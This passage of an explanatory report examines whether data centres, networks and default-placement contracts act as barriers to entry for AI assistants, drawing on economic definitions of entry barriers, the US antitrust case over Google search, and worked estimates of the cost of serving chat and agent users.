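# Data centres, networks and contracts as barriers to entry for AI assistants

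## What does it take to run an AI assistant, and when is that a barrier to entry?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made AI assistants popular, and it now competes with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and several others. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.

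Running an AI assistant for many people takes data centres, networks and a place on people's devices, and a handful of very large technology companies had all of these before ChatGPT existed. These requirements may shut out other firms by acting as barriers to entry, which are costs and obstacles that let established firms keep their prices or market share without attracting successful rivals. Economists have disagreed about the definition since the 1950s, and the same data centre is a barrier under one definition and an ordinary business expense under another.

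### From a phone to a data centre and back

People can reach an AI assistant on their phones by opening an app they installed or by pressing a button that the phone's maker has linked to one assistant. Any company that the app stores accept can offer an app, but only the phone's maker or a company that has a contract with it can put its assistant on the button.

Her question then travels over her mobile operator's network to the internet, and from there to a data centre that may be on another continent. The large technology companies carry such traffic much of the way on their own backbone, a long-distance fibre network that links their data centres to each other and to users' internet providers. A company without a backbone pays another company to carry its traffic. Either way, the amount of data is small, since a typed question and its answer come to a few kilobytes, less than a small photograph.

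The expensive part of running an AI assistant is the servers, which are fitted with AI chips, processors that do very many multiplications at once. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes three stages in handling a request. First, the request waits briefly while the server schedules it among others. Next, the chips process the whole question in parallel and produce the first token of the answer. A token is the unit of text that a model handles, about three quarters of an English word. Finally, each new token goes back through the model to produce the next, until the model produces a special end marker. This is why the reply appears on the user's screen piece by piece.

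A chip that did this for one user at a time would stand mostly idle. A single answer offers little to compute in parallel, as *TaxBreak* (2026) explains, so servers group many users' requests into a batch and process them together. Memory is the other constraint. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far. One copy of a model like GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, takes up about 750 gigabytes, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN. That fills the memory of roughly ten Nvidia H100 chips before they serve any users. The ten chips cost the same whether they answer one person or a full batch, so a company with a steady stream of questions pays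 less for each.

Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, about what a microwave oven uses in a second (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). The AI chips used 58 per cent of it, and the processors and memory of their host machines another 25 per cent. Electricity use becomes large only in aggregate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, for research and users together, reached about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

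The servers also need a trained model to run. To train one, engineers pass text through it for weeks or months on thousands of chips, adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. They do this once for each model, and the cost is the same however many people use the model afterwards. Running the finished model to answer users is called serving, or inference, and its cost grows with every question.

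Matsuoka estimates that one training run for a leading model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. Developing the model costs more because, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out, companies run a long series of experiments before the final training run. OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between research and serving users. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on serving, against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to near-final figures that Epoch AI took from reporting by The Information.

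### The incumbents and the newcomers

Five companies already ran services for a large part of the world's internet users before they offered an assistant of this kind. Google had search, the Android phone system and one of the largest fleets of data centres. Microsoft had Windows, Office and a cloud business, which rents computing capacity to other firms. Amazon had an even larger cloud business, Meta had Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Apple had the iPhone. These five are the incumbents, a term that refers to what they owned beforehand, so an incumbent can still trail in the market for assistants.

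OpenAI and Anthropic are the main newcomers. Both started with a research staff and a model, and both still own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a younger company that mainly rents out AI chips. So far, renting has not left them short of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used capacity equal in speed to 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's main AI laboratory 1.0 million. The ranges of the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead, and Google as a whole owns far more capacity than DeepMind, its AI laboratory, uses.

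SpaceXAI, which makes the assistant Grok, fits neither group well. Elon Musk started it in 2023 as xAI, it filled data centres of its own, and its parent SpaceX now rents part of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Matsuoka divides companies differently, by who holds chips that are already paid off. On that view, a company can be an incumbent in capacity and a newcomer in a product. Meta, for example, has long run data centres but has only now begun to rent them out.

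### One data centre, several verdicts

Different definitions of a barrier to entry can lead to very different conclusions about the same case. In a hypothetical example, an incumbent has built a data centre for 10 billion dollars and could sell it for 7 billion. The other 3 billion is a sunk cost, the part of an investment that a firm cannot recover when it leaves the market. A newcomer must build its own data centre, at the same price and with the same resale value.

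George Stigler would have found no barrier here. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, quote his 1968 definition of a barrier as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry and that firms already in it do not bear. Both firms in the example paid 10 billion and would lose 3 billion on leaving, so the newcomer differs only in having entered later.

Joe Bain, whose 1956 book opened the subject, held that a barrier to entry exists to the extent that established sellers can persistently charge more than the competitive price "without attracting new firms to enter the industry". By this definition, a data centre is a barrier if the incumbent holds its price well above cost for years and the newcomer still stays out, even though the data centre costs both firms the same.

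Whether a newcomer stays away depends on how large the market is compared with the sunk cost. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) models firms that sell the same product and choose how much to sell, with the price falling as total sales rise. Each firm's operating profit is proportional to 1/(n+1)², where n is the number of firms. Suppose a lone incumbent would earn 9 billion dollars over the life of its data centre, after running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in the resaleable part. Two firms would then earn 4 billion each, and three would earn 2.25 billion each. If entry requires a sunk cost of 3 billion, one rival enters and a second does not. The price then settles at two thirds of what the monopolist charged, still well above cost.

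In a smaller market where a lone firm earns 6 billion, two firms would earn about 2.7 billion each. That is less than the 3 billion it costs to enter, so nobody enters and the incumbent keeps its 6 billion after spending 3 billion. By Stigler's definition, neither market has a barrier, because the two firms' costs are the same. The incumbent's spending does not affect whether a newcomer enters. Schmalensee concluded that competition authorities should measure the height of a barrier by what the newcomer must sink, which is close to Bain's view.

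William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig shifted the argument from the size of a cost to its resale value. Their 1982 book described an ideal case, which they called a contestable market, where a newcomer can enter on equal terms and leave without loss. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, set out the logic. If the data centre would resell for the full 10 billion, a newcomer could build one, undercut the incumbent, take the profit and sell up as soon as the incumbent cut its price. That threat would leave the incumbent with no profit to protect, even if it were the only seller in the market. The barrier to entry is therefore the 3 billion that a newcomer would lose on resale, not the 7 billion it would recover. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, had already made the general point that sunk costs are barriers to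 entry and fixed costs, however large, are not.

Baumol granted that no real market is perfectly contestable. The market for AI assistants is far from it, because a newcomer has to make its gains before the incumbent reacts, and the incumbent can change its prices faster than the newcomer can build a data centre. A newcomer that rents chips by the month comes much closer to the ideal, provided a supplier will offer those terms.

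In 2004 McAfee, Mialon and Michael Williams tried to settle the dispute by giving each side's definition its own name. They call Stigler's kind an economic barrier. An antitrust barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if equally costly entry had happened immediately. They also distinguish a primary barrier, which is enough by itself, from an ancillary one, which only adds to the effect of others. The 3 billion is not an economic barrier, because the incumbent paid it too. It is only an ancillary barrier, because a firm that was sure of its customers would pay it.

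Uncertainty about demand gives a newcomer a reason to wait. If it builds now and finds too few users, it loses 3 billion dollars, but if it waits a year to see how demand develops, it loses only that year. While it waits, users pay the higher price. McAfee and Mialon conclude that sunk cost and uncertainty, neither decisive alone, combine into a primary antitrust barrier.

They give less weight to two of Bain's barriers, scale and the amount of capital required. They think scale deters newcomers only if customers are reluctant to switch, because otherwise an incumbent facing a large new rival may find it more profitable to cut its own output and make room. A person can install a second assistant in a minute, but a company that has built one into its office software will find switching harder. They also think most firms can raise the capital if entry is profitable. Anthropic's experience so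 far supports this view. Based on the company's building programme, Epoch AI judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

In all of these arguments, technology sets the cost of entry. In some industries, firms raise that cost themselves. Sutton (2007) studied these industries in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a book first published in 1991 that covers twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Where every firm needs the same plant, a growing market has room for more firms. Where customers respond to advertising or to a better product, the leaders spend more on both as the market grows, newcomers have to match them, and the number of serious competitors can stay small however large the market becomes. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested this on both kinds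 of market and found support for most of it. The minimum level of concentration was higher in markets with escalating spending, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew.

Serving looks like the first kind of cost and training like the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that increase is escalation in Sutton's sense, because spending on answering customers' questions follows demand and brings in revenue, while spending on the next model must come before anyone knows whether customers will prefer it.

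American judges have not settled on a definition either. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington followed Bain in a case against the telephone company AT&T and treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier. Two years later the appeals court in Chicago used Stigler's definition to find no barriers in the insurance business. The Ninth Circuit accepts either definition, according to a US submission to the OECD (FTC 2005). That court covers California, where most of the companies in this market have their headquarters. Schmalensee notes that antitrust practice has, on the whole, leaned towards Bain.

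### Three tests

Since no single definition has won, it is more useful to ask three questions about each thing an assistant needs. The first, which is Stigler's, is whether the newcomer pays more than the incumbent for the same thing. Matsuoka estimates that a firm buying chips in 2026 pays 17.4 cents for every petabyte of data the chips move from memory, 3.2 times the 5.4 cents paid by an incumbent with old H100s. But the lower figure leaves out what the incumbent originally paid for its chips. At a purchase price of 17,000 dollars per H100, Matsuoka's formula gives the incumbent a cost of about 17.4 cents too during the time it was still paying off the chip. An incumbent that paid more than 17,000 dollars had a higher cost than today's newcomer does, so the gap is not a barrier by Stigler's definition. It can still be one by Bain's, because the incumbent can now charge anything between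 5.4 and 17.4 cents and make money on its old chips, while the newcomer would lose money at those prices for as long as its hardware lasts.

A company that leaves the market can recover some of its spending on buildings and chips by reselling them, though chips lose value with each new generation. A training run has almost no resale value once competitors have released something better. Renting capacity does not always avoid the problem. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for capacity over several years, often whether or not the company uses it. The money is sunk on the day the company signs, and the company owns nothing it could sell.

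An input can be a barrier to entry when its sellers compete with the newcomer. Power companies do not run assistants, so a newcomer has little reason to fear that its electricity supplier favours a rival. But Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose assistant Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Anthropic's other chip suppliers include Amazon, which offers Alexa, and SpaceX, which offers Grok. Such a supplier could raise its prices, serve its own assistant first when capacity runs short, or decline to renew the contract. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies rivals something they need, or worsens its terms, so that they cannot compete. A newcomer can be exposed to foreclosure even if it pays the same price as everyone else and has no sunk costs.

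## Did the cost of infrastructure keep rivals out of web search?

A US court has examined this question. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google over the contracts that made its search engine the default, which a phone or web browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. Google's share of American search queries had risen from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89 per cent in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing, the largest rival, had about 6 per cent.

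To prove monopoly power, the government had to show what kept other companies from taking queries from Google. Judge Mehta found four barriers: the capital that a search engine needs, Google's control of the places where people search, its brand, and the quantity of user data it collects. On capital, he followed the appeals court's 1984 ruling in the AT&T case, which took Bain's view of barriers. He did not have to rank the four, because together they were enough for his ruling. But Microsoft, Apple and a start-up called Neeva faced these barriers with different resources, and their experiences help separate the effects of the barriers.

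### What a search engine costs

A search engine's software follows links across the web, copies the pages it finds and sorts the copies into a database called an index. When someone types a query, the engine picks out thousands of pages from the index that might answer it and ranks them. Pages change constantly, so the copying never stops. At the time of the trial, only Google and Microsoft kept a full index. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that competes on privacy, licensed their results from Microsoft's Bing.

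In late 2020 Google estimated what Apple would have to spend to build a rival search engine. Reproducing all of Google's search infrastructure would cost roughly $20 billion. If Apple needed only half of that infrastructure, it would spend $10 billion at the start and $4 billion a year afterwards. If it also spent a third as much as Google did on engineers and product managers, that would add $7 billion a year, more than 40 per cent of Apple's 2019 research budget. Apple estimated a lower figure of $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search technology.

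These sums are large, but a search engine with many users can cover them more easily. In 2020 Google spent $8.4 billion on running its search engine and $11.1 billion on its search advertising business. Bing's search advertising brought in $7.7 billion that year, so a company with Google's costs and Bing's revenue would have lost almost $12 billion. Google, which handled most queries, earned gross margins of 76 to 82 per cent every year from 2014 to 2021. Judge Mehta put the cost of answering one more query at close to zero, so nearly all the revenue from an extra search was profit.

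Despite margins like these, venture capitalists stayed away from search. John Giannandrea, who ran search at Google before Apple hired him in 2018, testified that a start-up "could not raise enough money" to build a good search engine at large scale. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court that Silicon Valley regarded search as its "biggest no fly zone". Investors would have had to put up billions before knowing whether anyone would use the product. McAfee and Mialon thought this combination of sunk cost and uncertain demand could keep entrants out.

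In 2021 Google paid Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers $26.3 billion for placement of its search engine, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American queries came through these placements, and another fifth came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves.

### Microsoft, Neeva and Apple

Microsoft had the data centres and invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, but Bing's share never rose above 12 per cent. Poor quality explains only part of that, since Judge Mehta found that by the time of the trial Bing was as good as Google on desktop computers. On phones Google was much better, and Bing had 1.3 per cent of queries.

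Some of this was Microsoft's own doing. It knew by 2007 that it was three to five years behind, and then it was slow to see that people would search on their phones. Judge Mehta accepted that Google's contracts had not caused those early mistakes, but he found that the contracts made them very hard to correct, because a search engine improves by recording what people type and which results they click. Google collected as much of this data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years.

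Microsoft also tried to pay Apple to use Bing on the iPhone. In 2015 it offered Apple 90 per cent of Bing's revenue from searches on Apple devices, a little under $20 billion over five years. It later offered all of the revenue, and even Bing itself. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same five years. Google had calculated in a study called "Alice in Wonderland" that Microsoft would have to give Apple 122 per cent of Bing's revenue to match what Google paid with a third of its own. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of the deal, testified that there was "no price" at which he would have switched, because he thought Bing was the worse product.

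Judge Mehta reasoned that to win a default from Google, a new search engine would have to match Google's payments and also compensate the partner for any revenue lost because users left or advertisements sold for less. Google does not have to provide this compensation to keep its defaults, so that cost arguably counts as a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

Neeva was founded by Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, and another former Google employee. It avoided much of the expense of building search infrastructure by at first answering every query with results licensed from Bing. By 2022 it answered about 60 per cent from its own index. It raised two substantial rounds of venture capital and charged a subscription instead of showing advertisements, later adding a free version. According to Mezha.Media, it had more than 600,000 users, most of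 them on the free plan. It closed its search engine in June 2023.

Ramaswamy told the court that Neeva could not get onto the major browsers and operating systems even as one of the options. Thurrott's *Neeva Shut Downs its Search Engine* quotes the farewell post, in which the founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine. One failed start-up is limited evidence, and the founders also gave other reasons for closing, including the rise of generative AI and the state of the economy, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*. Google blamed the subscription, which Judge Mehta thought was only part of the explanation. But Neeva does show that a small company could put a working search engine on the market without spending tens of billions, and that this was not enough to win users.

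Apple had the money to enter web search and controlled the devices. It had built software to copy the web and an index of its own, and its users made about 10 billion queries a week. But it also had an unusually good reason to stay out, because Google paid it around $20 billion in 2022 to make Google the default search engine in Safari, Apple's browser. That was nearly twice the payment in 2020, which equalled 17.5 per cent of Apple's operating profit.

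A search engine of Apple's own would have replaced some of that money with advertising revenue. In 2018 Apple estimated that even if it kept 80 per cent of the queries, it would lose more than $12 billion in the first five years after a break with Google. It also feared that a disappointing product would damage its reputation, and Cue said the engineers would have had to drop other work. Judge Mehta concluded that Google's payments helped to keep Apple out but were not the only reason.

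### What happened when people had to choose

Default placement is a strong barrier only if people stay with a search engine they would not otherwise have picked. The evidence for this is mixed. Google expected to lose 60 to 80 per cent of its iPhone queries if Apple replaced it as the default. But on Windows computers, where Microsoft's browser uses Bing by default, Google has 80 per cent of searches. Most of those searches go through Chrome, which people have to install, although Google's share was already that high when Chrome came out. Judge Mehta thought Google's quality and brand had probably weakened the default's effect on Windows.

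Mozilla changed the default search engine in its Firefox browser from Google to Yahoo in 2014. Google's share of Firefox queries fell from between 80 and 90 per cent to between 60 and 70, and recovered when Mozilla changed back three years later. In a 2016 trial, Mozilla made Bing the default for some users. Bing had kept 42 per cent of their searches after twelve days, and later kept between 20 and 35 per cent.

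Changes like these do not show why people stay or leave. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people. At the start, 96 per cent of participants used Google for most of their searches.

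The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and then guided them through the settings. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users chose Bing, so the effort of changing a setting was not what kept the others on Google.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. For $10, 58 per cent of Google users switched. Many had only a slight initial preference for Google, since an offer of $1 was enough to bring Bing's share to 31 per cent. Others felt strongly, and even $25 brought it only to 74 per cent. After the two weeks, the researchers asked participants to choose again without payment, and a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. In a later survey, 66 per cent of those who had stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

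The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Of those who accepted, 46 per cent were still using Bing two months later. Of those who stayed, 38 per cent said they wanted to, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or could not be bothered.

Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default placement works mainly because people never try anything else, which is close to what Neeva's founders wrote. In their model of the desktop market, built from the results, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if users faced no switching costs, paid attention and knew how good each search engine was. About three quarters of users would still prefer Google. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 percentage points to its share, but many people would end up with a search engine they liked less, a loss equivalent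 to $73 per person per year in the model.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and defaults are probably stronger on phones, where settings are harder to reach. The participants were younger, richer and better educated than American adults in general. Three of the researchers disclose that they had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth discloses having consulted for Google in litigation.

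Their estimate of the value of data differs from Judge Mehta's. Using Bing's internal records, they calculated that access to all of Google's data would raise the rate at which users click on Bing's results from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent and barely change market shares. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. At the trial, Google's expert Edward Fox attributed only 2.9 per cent of the quality gap between the two search engines to user data. Judge Mehta gave Fox's study little weight, partly because Google kept paying to store enormous amounts of data that, by Fox's account, it hardly needed.

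### Google's reply

Google says it won because its product was better. In its opening appeal brief in May 2026, it argued that it had prevailed "fair and square" and that no evidence showed its customers would have chosen a rival without the contracts, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes its claim that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave users the best experience and earned its partners the most.

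Judge Mehta had accepted much of this. He called Google the best search engine, particularly on phones, and agreed that it had kept innovating. But he objected that nobody else could make a serious bid, so there was no real competition for each contract. Apple had also asked in 2009 and 2012 to keep its share of the revenue without having to make Google the default, and Google refused.

The experiment supports part of each argument. Most people prefer Google when asked, as the company says, but a third of those who tried Bing properly changed their minds. Google's internal tests are also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on quality alone. In 2020 it deliberately made its results worse for about three months, by twice as much as removing Wikipedia from its index would have, and search revenue fell by less than 1 per cent.

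The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) in October 2026. The two sides also dispute the remedies, which bar exclusive contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google* (2025) reported that the remedies still allow Google to pay for default placement.

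### From search engines to assistants

The finding that people rarely try a second product probably applies to assistants too, but this habit may favour a different company. Google was the familiar name in search, whereas ChatGPT was the first assistant most people used, so the habit could protect OpenAI against Google. In its appeal, Google describes AI companies as "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history" without its search data. Google has an interest in saying so, because it wants the court to deny them that data, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can reach users without default placement.

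Money is also easier to raise for AI assistants than for search, and investors who would not fund search engines have funded several rival assistants. Google does have the advantage of its search profits. Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy specialists, argued to the appeals court in August 2026 that AI could not restrain Google's search monopoly because the monopoly had funded Google's AI, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share* (2026).

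A company that licensed Bing's results was renting a finished product, so it could hardly offer better answers than Bing. Apple's executives turned down DuckDuckGo partly for this reason, and Giannandrea described DuckDuckGo as a veneer on other search engines. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, rent chips and run their own models on them. Nobody offered search start-ups anything comparable on today's scale.

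The search index is still a problem for newcomers. Google built its early language models LaMDA and PaLM without user data, but an assistant needs an index to look up today's news or a shop's opening hours. Judge Mehta saw no sign that AI would soon replace copying, indexing and ranking the web. To offer such lookups, a newcomer must build an index, find another supplier, or license results from Google or Microsoft, which both offer competing assistants.

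The largest difference between search engines and AI assistants is the cost of growth. A popular search engine spread its fixed costs over more queries, and each extra query cost almost nothing. An assistant's costs rise with its popularity, so a newcomer that persuades millions of people to try its product, which Neeva could not do, then has to pay for the computing they use.

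## What does it cost to answer the questions of hundreds of millions of users?

The cost of serving depends on what a server costs per hour, how many tokens it can produce per second, and its utilisation, which is the share of that capacity that customers actually use. The formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly server cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $24 an hour, can produce 10,000 tokens a second and runs at 50 per cent utilisation. It produces 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.33.

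Suppose an assistant gives each of its 500 million users ten answers a day, each 500 tokens (about 375 words) long. That comes to 2.5 trillion tokens a day, which about 5,800 of these servers could supply for $1.2 billion a year, or $2.40 per user. The annual total is a little less than the $1.5 billion Matsuoka estimates for a single training run.

An agent is an assistant that works through a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. If each of the 500 million users had an agent that used 100 times as many tokens, the bill would be about $120 billion a year.

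### Replacing the assumptions with real figures

Most of a server's hourly cost is the purchase price of its chips. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hourly cost of an Nvidia A800, an older chip. Its price of 120,000 yuan, spread over three years, comes to $0.64 an hour. Electricity adds $0.08 and maintenance $0.06. The total of just under $0.80 leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the staff.

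Google's estimate of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt also suggests that electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 5 billion daily answers in the example would require $44 million of electricity a year, less than 4 per cent of the total cost.

Newer chips cost more per hour. A large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour to own and run an Nvidia GB300 and $1.22 for the older H200, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips. Companies that rent chips pay more. An index of transactions at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $24 in the example works out to $3 per chip, which is in the same range.

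DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, has published enough about its service to test the result. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, The Decoder reported. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072. That is 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading, or about two fifths of the $1.33 in the example.

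DeepSeek also reported that each server read 73,700 tokens a second or wrote 14,800. At those speeds, reading the day's input would take just over 95 servers and writing the day's output just over 131. The total of 227 is almost exactly the number DeepSeek used. A million tokens therefore cost about 6 cents to read and 30 cents to write.

At the prices DeepSeek charged for its R1 model, the day's tokens would have earned $562,027, more than six times what the servers cost. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists three reasons actual revenue was lower: DeepSeek charged much less for its other model, V3, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. The cost figure leaves out training and staff, but it shows that a fairly young company could serve a popular assistant for much less than it charged paying customers.

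A more recent estimate is lower still for some models. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a company that tracks the price of computing capacity, estimates that running an open-weight model on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens written. These figures assume full utilisation, and the cost doubles at 50 per cent.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per million tokens written | 500 million chat users, per year | The same users with agents (100 times the tokens) |
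|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $1.33 | $1.2 billion | $122 billion |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | $0.52 | $0.5 billion | $47 billion |
| Ornn, at 50 per cent utilisation | $0.24 to $0.70 | $0.2 to $0.6 billion | $22 to $64 billion |

The companies with the strongest closed models may well pay more than this, because a larger model generates text more slowly on the same chips. Even so, chat for 500 million people probably costs between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars a year. Any of the incumbents, or a newcomer backed by investors, could easily pay that.

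### Is a hundredfold increase realistic?

Data from coding agents suggest that models read far more than they write. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for serving models, summarised a collection of real coding-agent sessions. The median session had 43 turns, and in a typical turn the model read 142,000 tokens and wrote only 444. The input is so long because at every turn the agent sends the model the whole session so far, including the result of its latest action.

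Multiplying these medians gives a rough total of 6 million tokens read and 19,000 written per session. Almost all of the reading is cheap, because the servers reuse stored results from earlier turns for more than 96 per cent of the input. When SemiAnalysis ran similar sessions with DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model on GB300 chips, a million tokens, read and written together, cost 0.8 cents at 103 tokens a second per user, 2.9 cents at 168 and 11 cents at 234.

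A session would therefore cost between 5 and 67 cents, depending on the speed the user chooses. Ten chat answers cost about a quarter of a cent at DeepSeek's 2025 rate. Someone who ran about five sessions a day at the slowest speed, or one every two or three days at the fastest, would cost 100 times as much as a chat user. A professional programmer could easily do that, but most people who now use assistants for chat have no such work to give an agent, so $120 billion is better understood as the cost if they did.

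*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long sessions of this kind now dominate the traffic on companies' servers, and that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

### Where size helps

A large service saves money mainly through batching, because one fetch of the model's parameters from memory serves every request in the batch. When Zhuang and colleagues sent 2,993 medical questions to a model on two A800 chips, raising the number handled at once from 8 to 32 cut the total time from 1,387 seconds to 562 and the cost from $0.61 to $0.25.

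Raising the batch size from 64 to 128 saved only another 10 per cent and slowed each user's answer from 13 tokens a second to 7, slow enough to annoy a reader. Users' patience, as well as the number of requests, therefore limits how far larger batches can reduce costs.

Large models need more users before batching becomes efficient. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a technical analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that different requests use different experts, so a large batch can force the chips to load nearly the whole model and lose much of the saving from using only a few experts per token.

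The remedy is to spread the experts over many servers, so that each chip keeps only a few in memory and handles all users' tokens that need those experts. DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists this technique and load balancing between servers among the methods behind its low costs. Spreading the experts works only if enough tokens arrive at once to keep every expert busy. Since each token uses about an eighteenth of the model, this takes roughly eighteen times as many tokens as keeping a conventional model busy.

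Reusing computation saves money too. When two requests begin with the same text, the server can load its stored results for that text instead of calculating them again. DeepSeek did this for 56 per cent of the tokens its models read in 2025, and charged R1 customers 14 cents per million for them instead of 55. A larger service has more customers who send the same text, such as a popular document. But agents mostly reuse the earlier turns of their own sessions, and a small company can store those as well as a large one.

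Finally, a large service needs proportionally fewer spare servers. Users send requests at random moments, so a company that wants to answer promptly must keep some servers free for bursts. These bursts partly cancel out when there are many users. A rule of thumb from queueing theory is that the number of spare servers should be about twice the square root of the average number of busy ones. A company with 100 busy servers therefore needs about 20 spare ones, or 20 per cent extra, while a company with 10,000 needs about 200, or 2 per cent.

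The rule was made for systems where each server handles one customer at a time, such as call centres. An AI server handles dozens or hundreds of requests at once, which evens out many of the bursts, so a small company probably needs fewer spare servers than the rule implies.

### Why the daily peak remains

The square-root rule assumes that users act independently, but most people in a country work and sleep at the same hours. Suppose demand keeps 10,000 servers busy by day and 5,000 by night, for an average of 7,500. The company needs 10,200 servers including spares, so its utilisation is 74 per cent. A company a hundredth of the size, with 100 busy servers by day and 50 by night, needs 120 and reaches 63 per cent. The larger company's cost per token is 15 per cent lower, but further growth would reduce that cost very little, because nearly all of the company's remaining idle capacity comes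 from lower demand at night.

Companies can use their servers for other work when demand is low. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its busiest and moved some of them to research and training at night, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). If it had kept all 278 serving users around the clock, each token would have cost 23 per cent more. Any company that trains its own models can do this, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Having users on several continents also evens out demand, since they are awake at different hours. An incumbent with a cloud business can also rent idle servers to its cloud customers, although their demand tends to peak at the same times of day.

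### At what size does the advantage run out?

Most of the savings seem to be available to fairly small services. The V4 Pro test reached its lowest cost with about 415 sessions running at once. Each user in the chat example spends about 49 seconds a day receiving answers at that speed, so about 740,000 users, spread evenly over the day, would keep 415 requests running. Chat requests are lighter than those in the test, so the servers could probably handle more of them at once. The real threshold for chat may therefore be a few million users, which is still a small fraction of 500 million.

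DeepSeek's figures support this. The 500 million users in the example would write fifteen times as many tokens a day as DeepSeek's models did, but DeepSeek's servers already cost far less than it would have earned at its list prices. A newcomer with a few hundred servers and good engineers is probably not at a great disadvantage in serving costs.

A smaller company is at a much greater disadvantage in the cost of training, which it has to spread over fewer tokens. If a company trains one model a year for $1.5 billion, that adds $1.64 to the cost of each million tokens when 500 million chat users share it. With 50 million users it adds $16.40, many times the cost of serving those tokens. Google had the same kind of advantage in web search, where one index served every query. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found some sign that companies spread the cost in this way. A 1 per cent higher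 training cost went with a price only 0.43 per cent higher, although that estimate comes from only 18 models.

### Do the incumbents serve more cheaply?

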